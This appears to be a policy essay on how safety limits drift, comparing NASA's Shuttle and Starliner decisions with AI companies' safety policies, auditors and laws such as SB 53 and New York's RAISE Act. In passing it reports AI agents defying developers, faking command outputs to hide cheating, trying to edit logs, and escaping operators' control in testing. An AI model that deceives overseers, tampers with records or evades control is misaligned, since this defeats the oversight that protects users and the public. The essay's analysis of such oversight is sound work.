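Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety rules wasn't drift, because the company made the changes openly. It called the rewrite comprehensive, explained it and kept the old versions online, so critics could compare them with the new one and object. This openness doesn't make the new rules safer, but it lets everyone see which promises the company has withdrawn.

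In 2024, Anthropic used a footnote to widen the escape clause in its pause commitment, and its changelog for that version doesn't mention the change. Williams and Freund write that many people continued to think the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

The research threshold is a borderline case. On its website, Anthropic described the April change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy's substance, though in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the definition. Anthropic also disclosed the updated threshold in a separate section of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. But a reader who saw only one revision at a time could miss that the February, April and July revisions had all made the threshold harder to cross.

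The public statement that AI had "not yet" doubled the pace of research did not appear in the changelog, because Anthropic had not changed the rule. METR could question the wording only because it had also read the private report.

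## Safeguards that change who may relax a limit

Anthropic wrote and twice revised its threshold for automated research, and decided for itself when it had met that threshold. Shuttle managers at NASA were similarly responsible both for keeping to the launch schedule and for deciding whether lost foam was a reason to delay it. Several safeguards leave the limit unchanged but give outsiders, or colleagues with no schedule to keep, the power to relax it or to check on those who do.

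### An authority that owns the requirements

In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board chose to recommend changing NASA's structure, which it thought was more likely to work than better procedures or grounding the Shuttle for good. It proposed an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would write the Shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyse hazards and trends across the whole vehicle, and independently verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

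Under this arrangement, the program's managers could not have classified the foam loss on STS-112 as merely an "action" on their own. They would have needed a waiver from engineers whose budget they didn't control before flying in breach of the debris requirement. The recommendation doesn't mention appeals, so a program that disagreed would presumably have had to meet the requirement, persuade the authority or take the dispute to NASA's administrator.

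The authority also needed engineers of its own. The Board wrote that safety staff had to choose between "rubber-stamping" the program's analyses and trying to win an argument against people who almost always had more information. In 2002 a task force had suggested giving an independent safety office one of "three keys" to the certificate of flight readiness, so that it could stop any launch. The Board did not think this was a perfect solution. One weakness is that a veto over the certificate takes effect when a delay is most expensive. Control over waivers, by contrast, would have let engineers object when the foam ramp first failed, almost 20 years before *Columbia*'s last flight.

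The Board took its models from organizations that already worked this way. In SUBSAFE, the US Navy's program for keeping submarines from flooding, a manager who wants to adjust a requirement needs approval from both the body that owns it and the body that verifies compliance. Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit, independently verifies each rocket launch for the Air Force. The Board credited this work for a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

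These records are encouraging, but they can't show how much the structure contributed. The Navy's chance of an accident per reactor-year has a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 1,800, but its relentless crew training may also help explain that low risk. The Air Force and commercial customers did not necessarily launch the same rockets or spend the same amount on them. The Board also chose these organizations because they had succeeded, so its comparison leaves out any that had a similar structure and failed.

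### What NASA built instead

NASA first created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center to provide independent testing, analysis and review (NASA, 2004). According to NASA's plan, the centre had its own engineering chain of command, received its funding through the safety office, and gave every employee another route for raising technical concerns. This addressed the shortage of independent analysis, but the centre gave advice and did not control waivers. Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Science Committee, said NASA's initial ideas for reorganizing fell "significantly short of the mark", according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*.

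In late 2004 NASA came closer to the Board's proposal by giving its chief engineer a role in approving launches that was independent in management and funding (Government Executive, *Risky Business*, 2005). Selected engineers across the agency exercised technical authority on the chief engineer's behalf. But after Michael Griffin became administrator and *Discovery* flew in July 2005, NASA moved this authority into its existing engineering organizations. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe three kinds of authority, for engineering, safety and health, held by individuals at different levels of the agency.

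NASA says this carries out the Board's recommendation. The new arrangement probably kept the authorities closer to the hardware, but it also put them back among the people whose work they judged.

NASA used the system to settle a disagreement over launching STS-121 in July 2006. The program wanted to launch, but NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, objected because foam covering some of the tank's brackets could break off. They appealed to Griffin, who decided to launch. He wrote in NASA's *From the Administrator* (2013) that the process had "worked well" because a decision of that size deserved top management's attention.

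He had a point, since the engineers' objections before *Challenger* never reached top management. But technical authority gave its holders only a right of appeal in this case, although the Board had recommended giving them sole power over waivers. The final decision belonged to someone who also had to answer to Congress for the schedule.

In an early official review, an independent task group found that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 15 recommendations for returning to flight, according to BTW Media. However, those recommendations mostly concerned hardware, because the Board had treated most of the organizational reforms as conditions for continuing to fly rather than for returning to flight.

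### Starliner and Orion

Boeing's Starliner capsule tested the arrangement in June 2024, when it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and Starliner could not move forward until the crew and controllers had recovered some of them. NASA eventually brought the capsule back without its crew. The astronauts had expected to stay one or two weeks but came home on a SpaceX capsule nine months after launch.

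Thrusters had also failed on Starliner's two earlier uncrewed flights. Aerospace America reported that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said investigations of those flights often stopped before reaching the cause or accepted the problem as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA then accepted the risk of further failures on the crewed flight. *We failed them* (The Space Review, 2026) reports that investigators NASA later appointed found it had done so "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues".

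NASA also waived a requirement for how many failures the thrusters on the crew module (the part that returns to Earth) had to tolerate. The Board had wanted a single authority to be responsible for waivers of this kind. The *Annual Report 2024* (2025) of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created to watch over safety at NASA, says it was unclear how NASA had made this decision, apparently without the flight or test data to justify it. One of the crew module's thrusters failed when the capsule returned empty. If the only remaining backup had failed too, any crew aboard would have died.

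The contract is part of the explanation. NASA was buying a transport service and took what investigators called a "hands-off approach", so it never learned enough about the spacecraft to judge it properly. Even an engineer with full power to refuse a waiver can do little with that power if only the contractor has the data. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that the panel found the same problem in other NASA contracts in its next annual review and recommended changing how the agency buys spacecraft.

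NASA did make the cautious choice about the crew's return. According to The Space Review, officials said at the time that the decision was unanimous, and the program manager, Steve Stich, described the earlier debate as "a tense technical discussion" and denied that it had been a shouting match. But some of the 66 people investigators interviewed recalled yelling, and some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The cautious side still won, partly because the astronauts could wait on the space station and a second company could bring them back.

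NASA also took 20 months to classify the flight as a mishap. The advisory panel found that the delay had left staff confused about who had authority over which decisions. It recommended a rule requiring a prompt declaration after any event that affects crew safety. Such a rule would make it harder for a program to avoid an investigation by choosing a milder label. The investigation produced 61 recommendations (Grush, Johnsson and Pashankar, 2026), but it is too early to know whether they will work. In June 2026 NASA and Boeing were still resolving the propulsion problems, and the date of the next flight, which will be uncrewed, was under review (Spaceflight Now, *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*, 2026).

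The heat shield on Orion, NASA's capsule for Moon missions, is a more encouraging case. On an uncrewed test flight in 2022, charred material broke away from the shield in more than 100 places, which engineers had not predicted. NASA spent about two years investigating the cause. Ground tests indicated that trapped gas had built up pressure and cracked the material. In December 2024, NASA announced that it would keep the same shield for Artemis II, the first flight with a crew, but change the capsule's path through the atmosphere to reduce the cracking.

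This looks more like recalibration than NASA's handling of the O-rings did, because NASA had an explanation, tested it and changed the flight accordingly. Charles Camarda, a former Shuttle astronaut, publicly disputed that NASA understood the cracking well enough to fly a crew. A safe landing can't settle the dispute, because one success still leaves an upper bound of 95% on the risk.

According to NASA's summary of the 2025 report, the panel saw progress on Artemis II but listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. The panel also concluded that NASA could not carry out the next mission, Artemis III, as planned with appropriate safety margins. Two days later, NASA announced major changes to the Artemis program, though Isaacman suggested the timing was a coincidence.

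### Independent accident investigation

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but does not certify aircraft, so it has no earlier approval of its own to defend. It can subpoena evidence, publishes its findings, and recommends changes to regulators and companies. Barkett and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, mainly because companies assess themselves in secret and this body would publish its findings.

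The NTSB's contribution to safer flying is hard to measure because aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved. The agency's best-known weakness is that it cannot order anyone to act. After a head-on collision in Connecticut in 1969, it began calling for systems that automatically stop trains. American railways finished installing them in 2020, and only because Congress required them to by law. The NTSB also relies on manufacturers for technical help during investigations because they know their own machines best.

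METR wants AI companies to log incidents in which agents defy their developers or users, and to let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. It had published a report on 44 such incidents in May 2026. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to have the ability to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. They could also test explanations by removing parts of the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changed. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

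METR and Redwood Research had much less access than this when they examined the Hugging Face breach. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigation did not cover whether the safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had spread, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The two groups did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not check its claims.

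The investigators also had to consider whether the evidence was reliable. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false command outputs that agents had deliberately produced, often to test a way of hiding cheating. Agents also tried to edit the records afterwards, though the investigators saw no sign that any agent had changed the original transcripts. Future investigators may need copies of the logs stored where agents cannot reach them.

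### Confidential reporting

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the airline whose plane crashed.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets people report such near misses outside the company where they happened. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes the names and shares what it learns. The FAA had first tried to collect the reports itself, but people were reluctant to confess to a regulator that could punish them. The FAA pays for the system and generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, but not for crimes or accidents.

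The system has received more than a million reports, so people evidently trust it. But because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports can't show whether a hazard is becoming more common. A confidential channel also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the reports. NASA had an anonymous safety reporting system for its own staff before *Columbia*, yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that dissenting opinions did not easily move up through the agency.

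Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar no-fault system for AI. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, already requires large AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, but those reports go to the company. An outside system would have to protect employees who could be identified even with their names removed. A report about one training run might point to a team of five, whereas a pilot's report could have come from any of thousands of people. The organization receiving the reports might therefore have to combine several before sharing them.

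### Formal standing for dissent

Barkett and colleagues also want companies to record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them up a chain that does not include the managers under pressure to release a product. This would create a record of who accepted a risk and why, and objectors would not have to bypass a superior to be heard.

Naval Reactors' leaders encourage minority opinions, and when nobody offers one, management must critically examine the proposal itself. When Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with launching *Challenger* and nobody spoke, NASA's managers could treat the silence as agreement. Under the Naval Reactors rule, he would have had to examine the case for launching himself.

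The evidence that such procedures work comes mostly from individual cases. On STS-121 a formal objection reached the administrator, and he overruled it. On Starliner, staff could dissent, but investigators found that the optimistic way some managers presented data discouraged them from doing so. One interviewee compared opposing the majority to "pushing a rock uphill". The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had said a year earlier that open retaliation at NASA was very unlikely. That may well have been true, but people can be discouraged from dissenting even if they don't fear for their jobs.

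The other weakness is that a dissent procedure triggered only by a formal decision misses the weeks in which managers settle on what they expect to do. NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, recalled that at one stage of the Starliner debate, the question was whether people had the data they needed, so there was not yet a decision to dissent from.

A rule requiring a written answer would not have helped the OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring, because executives did reply to them. Someone other than those executives would also have needed the power to slow the tests.

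### Auditors for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that outside experts regularly verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information. It describes four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous checks meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Stating the level would let the public know how much an audit could have found and keep a company from passing off a brief inspection as a thorough one.

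Some outside reviews have been useful, including METR's review of Anthropic's risk report. But METR had no power to make Anthropic change its "not yet" or publish the redacted evidence.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary. Barkett and colleagues argue for evaluators whose access does not depend on the developer's cooperation and whose funding comes from someone else. An auditor hired by the company would not meet the funding condition, and would meet the access condition only if the contract guaranteed access that the company could not later withdraw.

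An internal safety team can see much more and act sooner than an outside overseer, but it works for the company. A team that can only advise would resemble NASA's Shuttle safety office before the *Columbia* accident. NASA's experience suggests asking who sets the team's budget, whether it can refuse a waiver, and who can overrule it.

### Access, and auditors who drift

METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, which removed one reason to go easy on the company, but they still needed its permission. Greenblatt thanked OpenAI for arranging conversations with staff and providing the transcripts, and called this an excellent precedent. It probably was, since few companies have shown outsiders so much of their agents' private reasoning. But an evaluator that wants similar access again has a reason to accept a narrow scope and be polite about it. A law could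 remove that reason by giving investigators a right to the evidence, as the NTSB has, though they might still need the company's engineers to help them understand it.

Access doesn't stop an auditor's standards from drifting. In 1996 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed NASA's new contract for running the Shuttle and concluded that the streamlining had not created "unacceptable flight or ground risks". By 1999, after several close calls, another independent team was warning about the effects of cost-cutting. The panel may have been right about what it saw in 1996, when the contract had barely started, but in that case NASA needed another review sooner.

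Auditors' standards can slip further when the companies they audit pay them. Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year field experiment with factories in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. The researchers assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

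This is stronger evidence than any of the NASA cases because the researchers compared the two systems directly. AI companies could copy the random assignment and the central fund fairly easily. Repeating the measurements would be harder, since a second auditor would need the same access as the first, and AI has no equivalent of a legal limit on smoke.

The White House's timetable makes this problem worse at first. The six companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December, but the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. Until then, an auditor may have little to compare a company's controls with except that company's past practice or that of its competitors.

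## Safeguards that change how a limit is written and revised

Even an auditor with full access and no ties to a company can let a limit drift as easily as the company's own managers would, if the auditor judges the company's results against last year's. Organizations can guard against this by changing the rules for writing and revising the limit.

The easiest change is to report every new result next to both the original requirement and the previous result, which protects against a shifting reference point. NASA managers were comparing the Shuttle's foam damage with the amount they were used to, while the written requirement still allowed no debris from the critical part of the tank. Stating that requirement in each flight review would have meant somebody had to explain the gap every time, although it wouldn't have stopped managers from flying. This safeguard fails if nobody ever wrote the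 requirement down, or if the organization has since changed what it counts.

### One limit under three rules

The following example is invented. An oversight body watches an organization whose AI agents take 100,000 consequential actions a year, such as refusing a loan or changing a live database. The body tracks the share of these actions that no person reviewed, and sets a limit of 5%. Over five years the share is 4, 6, 7, 9 and 12%, with no visible harm. (Each figure is what the share would be if nobody intervened, and the body learns it early enough in the year to order more reviews.)

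The share never rises by more than three points from one year to the next, but it ends up at more than twice the limit the body originally set.

Suppose first that the limit may rise by up to two points after each harmless year. If the body uses the whole allowance, the limit goes from 5% to 7, 9, 11 and 13%, always just above the results. The unreviewed share triples in five years without forcing anyone to make a decision.

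Under a fixed limit of 5%, the body must decide in year 2 and every later year whether to order more reviews or sign a waiver.

The third rule allows the limit to rise only after a separate review of the whole change since the original 5%. This rule also forces a decision in year 2. Suppose the review takes the rest of that year and the limit then rises to 10%. The next decision comes in year 5, and anyone who then wants 12% has to justify a rise from 5%, not from 10%.

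Now suppose the original limit was too strict, and 10% would have been safe all along. Under the fixed limit, staff check 14,000 extra actions in years 2 to 5, but only 2,000 of those checks are necessary. At 15 minutes each, the other 12,000 waste 3,000 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work.

Under the third rule, staff waste 250 hours on extra checks in year 2 while they wait for the outcome. The review takes another 750 hours if it examines a random sample of 3,000 actions of the kind that would go unchecked. If none of them contains a serious error, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious errors is about 1 in 1,000.

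| Rule | Limit in years 1 to 5 | First forced decision | Hours spent unnecessarily if 10% was safe | Unreviewed actions above 5% if 5% was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises after harmless years | 5, 7, 9, 11, 13% | None in five years | 0 | 14,000 |
| Fixed | 5% throughout | Year 2 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Rises only after a cumulative review | 5, 5, 10, 10, 10% | Year 2 | 1,000, including the review | 0 if the review refuses, 11,000 if it wrongly allows 10% |

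The rising limit wastes no work, but it does badly even if 10% was safe, because in year 5 it lets through 2,000 too many actions. The third rule looks best here, though it depends heavily on the quality of the review, and a careless review would do almost as much harm as the rising limit.

The third rule also depends on scale. With 10,000 actions a year instead of 100,000, the fixed limit would waste only 300 hours, which would not justify a 750-hour study. Even after a good study, the body must still use judgment, since an error rate of 1 in 1,000 among 10,000 unreviewed actions means ten serious errors a year.

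### Waivers on one list, with end dates

Twenty waivers that each add a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster together add about 2%, though each looks negligible on its own. Keeping a running record of all waivers and having reviewers read it as a whole protects against this accumulation, especially when different departments sign the waivers.

Feynman used such records, along with interviews, to reconstruct how NASA's engine rules had loosened. The certification criteria came with a history of waivers and deviations, and the flight reviews preserved the arguments for accepting each risk. He found that the history of the engines' oxygen pump was very similar to that of the cracked blades in the fuel pump. Much of the evidence was therefore on paper before the *Challenger* accident, but NASA seems to have lacked someone whose job was to read it in sequence.

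The record can also grow too long for anyone to read. NASA let many of the Shuttle's 3,233 waivers go unreviewed for years.

Expiry dates are meant to prevent that sort of neglect. A waiver lapses on a set day unless someone renews it, so a temporary exception can't become permanent because everyone has forgotten it. But if each of those 3,233 waivers had lasted two years, NASA would have had to renew six or seven every working day, and officials would probably have signed most of them with little thought.

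Expiry also does little if renewing a waiver is as easy as signing the first one. Each waiver of the O-ring launch constraint covered a single flight, and NASA still issued six in a row. An organization could make each renewal harder than the last. The first renewal might need only the original signatory's approval, while the second would need approval from an authority outside the program and new evidence about the hazard, which could not include the previous waiver.

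### Deciding before the results are in

Once people know a result, they can usually find a reason to accept it. Deciding on the response beforehand makes this harder. For example, the body in the invented case could decide in year 1 that if the unreviewed share passes 5%, the agents will lose permission to change live databases until the share falls back below 5%.

Some AI companies already use rules like this. Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, and OpenAI has a rule for pausing after the most severe alerts. The Claude Code rule is harder to ignore because software carries it out, while OpenAI's depends on people agreeing about which alerts are most severe.

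A company can also repeal the required response when it gets close to the trigger, as Anthropic did with its "affirmative case" requirement. Having any repeal take effect only after the next result would prevent this, but the company would sometimes have to enforce a bad rule one more time.

A fixed response also doesn't help if nobody takes the measurement that triggers it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under which it assigns each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control, with safeguards for each tier. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had not assigned tiers to any of its major models since May. Without a published tier, outsiders can't tell which safeguards OpenAI had promised for a model.

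Barkett and colleagues want the burden of proof to fall on whoever wishes to proceed. They apply this to staged deployment, in which a company releases a model to a few users first and then to more. If the company advances by default unless someone finds a failure, it reverses the burden of proof, as happened to Thiokol's engineers the night before *Challenger*'s launch. They would instead require positive evidence of safety before each advance and set fixed conditions for rolling back a release. The people with authority to halt a release would be independent of those with authority to approve it.

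A rule that requires evidence before work can proceed needs a stated standard of proof, or people will accept whatever evidence they happen to have. The standard also has to be achievable, since showing that failures are very rare can take more trials than anyone could run. The people asking to proceed normally choose the tests, so they can satisfy the rule with easy ones.

Barkett and colleagues also propose requiring separate evidence of safety for each more capable generation of models. They would treat earlier successful releases as "precedent rather than proof". This would stop a company from carrying one model's clean record over to the next, but somebody has to decide when a model is new. Ten updates that each raised the failure rate by 20% would multiply it by about six, even if no single update seemed large enough to justify fresh tests. Repeating old tests may not be enough, because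 a newer model may be better at recognizing them.

In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its project has failed and works out how. Barkett and colleagues recommend one before each deployment because people who must construct a plausible path to disaster must also state how much risk they are accepting. They cite a 2007 article on the method by the psychologist Gary Klein.

For the invented example, the team might assume that in year 5 an agent has wiped the organization's customer records. Working backwards, it might find that nobody had classed changes to backups as consequential, that the one engineer who would have spotted the mistake had left, and that the body had raised the limit because the previous year had been quiet. The team could then check whether the first two are already true.

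Pre-mortems should make people less reassured by an uneventful record. The near-miss experiments offer some indirect support, since participants who thought of a near miss as a disaster that almost happened were more careful afterwards. But a team can imagine only failures that fit what it believes. The NRC's staff thought leaking boric acid would dry out harmlessly, so a pre-mortem on Davis-Besse in 2001 could easily have missed the hole in the reactor's lid. A pre-mortem also achieves nothing if the company has already settled on a release date and nobody has to respond to the findings.

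The evidence for all these safeguards is thin, and none has support comparable to the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. NASA kept waiver records and issued waivers for single flights, and both failed to prevent an accident, though NASA used neither in the stricter form described here. Some companies have adopted fixed responses to AI alerts, but too recently to show much about whether they work. Barkett and colleagues recommend conditional deployment, pre-mortems and requiring fresh evidence for each generation, but report no trial of any of them.

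### Rigid limits, ignored alarms and gamed numbers

A permanently fixed limit stops an organization from learning, as the 3,000 wasted hours show. But an organization can compare results with the original requirement without keeping that requirement forever. Under the third rule, the body can raise its limit as far as the evidence allows. It also learns more than under the rising limit, because it has to study unreviewed actions instead of counting years without incident.

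A credible way to get a limit raised may also encourage honesty. Anthropic argued that companies are less willing to declare a threshold crossed when the consequences are burdensome. A review with a real chance of approval should weaken that reluctance but won't remove it, since a company may still expect to be refused.

Another objection is that people ignore frequent alarms. This is a serious problem for a fixed limit, which in the example produces four alarms in four years about the same trend. By the fourth, the oversight body may well sign off without reading, much as Claude Code users approved almost every permission prompt.

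Each alarm should lead to a repair or a formal review of the limit, so that the same alarm doesn't keep recurring without a response. After a review, the organization could group repeats into one report, but it has to keep counting them and show the total next to the original requirement. Otherwise a recurring problem can gradually get less attention, as foam damage did once NASA called it "in-family".

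Managers can also game a measured quantity. In year 5 of the example, 12,000 of the 100,000 consequential actions go unreviewed. If managers reclassify 8,000 of those as routine, only 4,000 of the remaining 92,000 are unreviewed. The share falls to 4.3%, within the original limit, even though people check no more actions than before. Managers could also keep every action on the list and have someone click "approve" without looking.

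The body can expose the first trick by recalculating old results whenever a definition changes and publishing both series. A reader would then see 12% under the old definition next to 4.3% under the new one. To detect empty approvals, the body would need a second measure, such as how often reviewers catch errors testers have planted. People can game that too, for instance by learning what planted errors look like, but gaming both measures takes more effort.

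### Making a limit harder to loosen than to tighten

A fair-minded board can still let a limit drift if most of the proposals it hears push in one direction. Managers notice the burden of a strict limit every week, but they may notice the danger of a loose one only after an accident. Suppose they send the board ten proposals over a decade, eight to loosen the limit and two to tighten it. If the board approves half of each, it loosens the limit four times and tightens it once.

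One remedy is to make a limit harder to loosen than to tighten. A single safety manager might be able to tighten it at once, while loosening it would require new evidence, a cumulative review and a second signature. This makes most sense when a loose limit would cause severe harm that is hard to reverse. For routine code edits, which people can usually undo, the extra work could outweigh the benefit.

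The drawback is that people may hesitate to tighten a limit if they expect a struggle to undo it later. Limits could also accumulate until staff start working around them. It would help to try a stricter limit for six months and set a date on which somebody must choose between the old limit and the new one. If the trial lapsed without that choice, the limit would loosen without anyone deciding that it should.

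Anthropic's 2026 policy moved partly in the opposite direction. According to Williams and Freund, the company previously planned strong future safeguards by default and would weaken them only if competitors lacked similar ones. It now plans weaker safeguards by default and will strengthen them only if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

However, the same policy contains a safeguard of this kind. If Anthropic's decision to proceed relies partly on how little its models add to the risk from other developers' models, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. This makes it harder to use other developers' risk as a reference point, which is particularly tempting. It is a weaker check than outside approval because both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

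### Laws that make companies explain their changes

When Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus in 2025, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published by the journalism site Obsolete, drew attention to a change in one of the company's earliest promises, about its ASL-4 standard. Anthropic's version-history page did not highlight the change, but a marked-up PDF linked from that page discussed it. At the time, no American law required the company to point out the change.

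California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets such a duty. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

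New York's RAISE Act copies the 30-day duty almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and from 2028 the state will publish yearly summaries. Both states require regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, by default every three months. A company in California can choose a different reasonable schedule and just inform the state, but in New York the oversight office has to agree to it, which could matter for drift.

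The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so nobody can yet say how the law works in practice (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The new office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By mid-November it had opened registration for developers, and the state's attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

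In Europe, the Code of Practice requires a changelog with a similar explanation, but it goes to a regulator, the Commission's AI Office, whereas the American laws require the explanation to be public. METR (2025) has drafted a model framework that combines the Code with SB 53, with sections on what should trigger a reassessment, what it should cover and how to keep the changelog.

None of these rules sets a limit on loss of human control. The American duties protect mainly against unannounced changes to a written policy, but a company can publish its justification up to 30 days after the change, by which time it may have released a model under the new rule. Nobody has to approve the change. A company could also raise a 5% limit to 10% in ten steps of half a percentage point and argue that no single step was material. The states require the same explanation whether a company loosens or tightens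 its framework.

A company may also have more than one framework. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and calls its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy "voluntary". If only the compliance framework counts under the law, the law did not require Anthropic to explain why it rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic did explain, at length, but another company might not. The ban on misleading statements would still apply, because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

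The dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers involves the same problem. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors the company, alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026 by not following the framework it had published. OpenAI assessed its new models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied, and that the newer document explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI used a standard that left out loss of control, a danger its agents had just demonstrated.

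SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single $1 million penalty would cost any of them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Publicity may worry these developers more. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, after the Hugging Face breach (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

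California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Its first page cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Those laws may let a court order OpenAI to change how it runs its tests, which a duty to publish and explain a framework does not.
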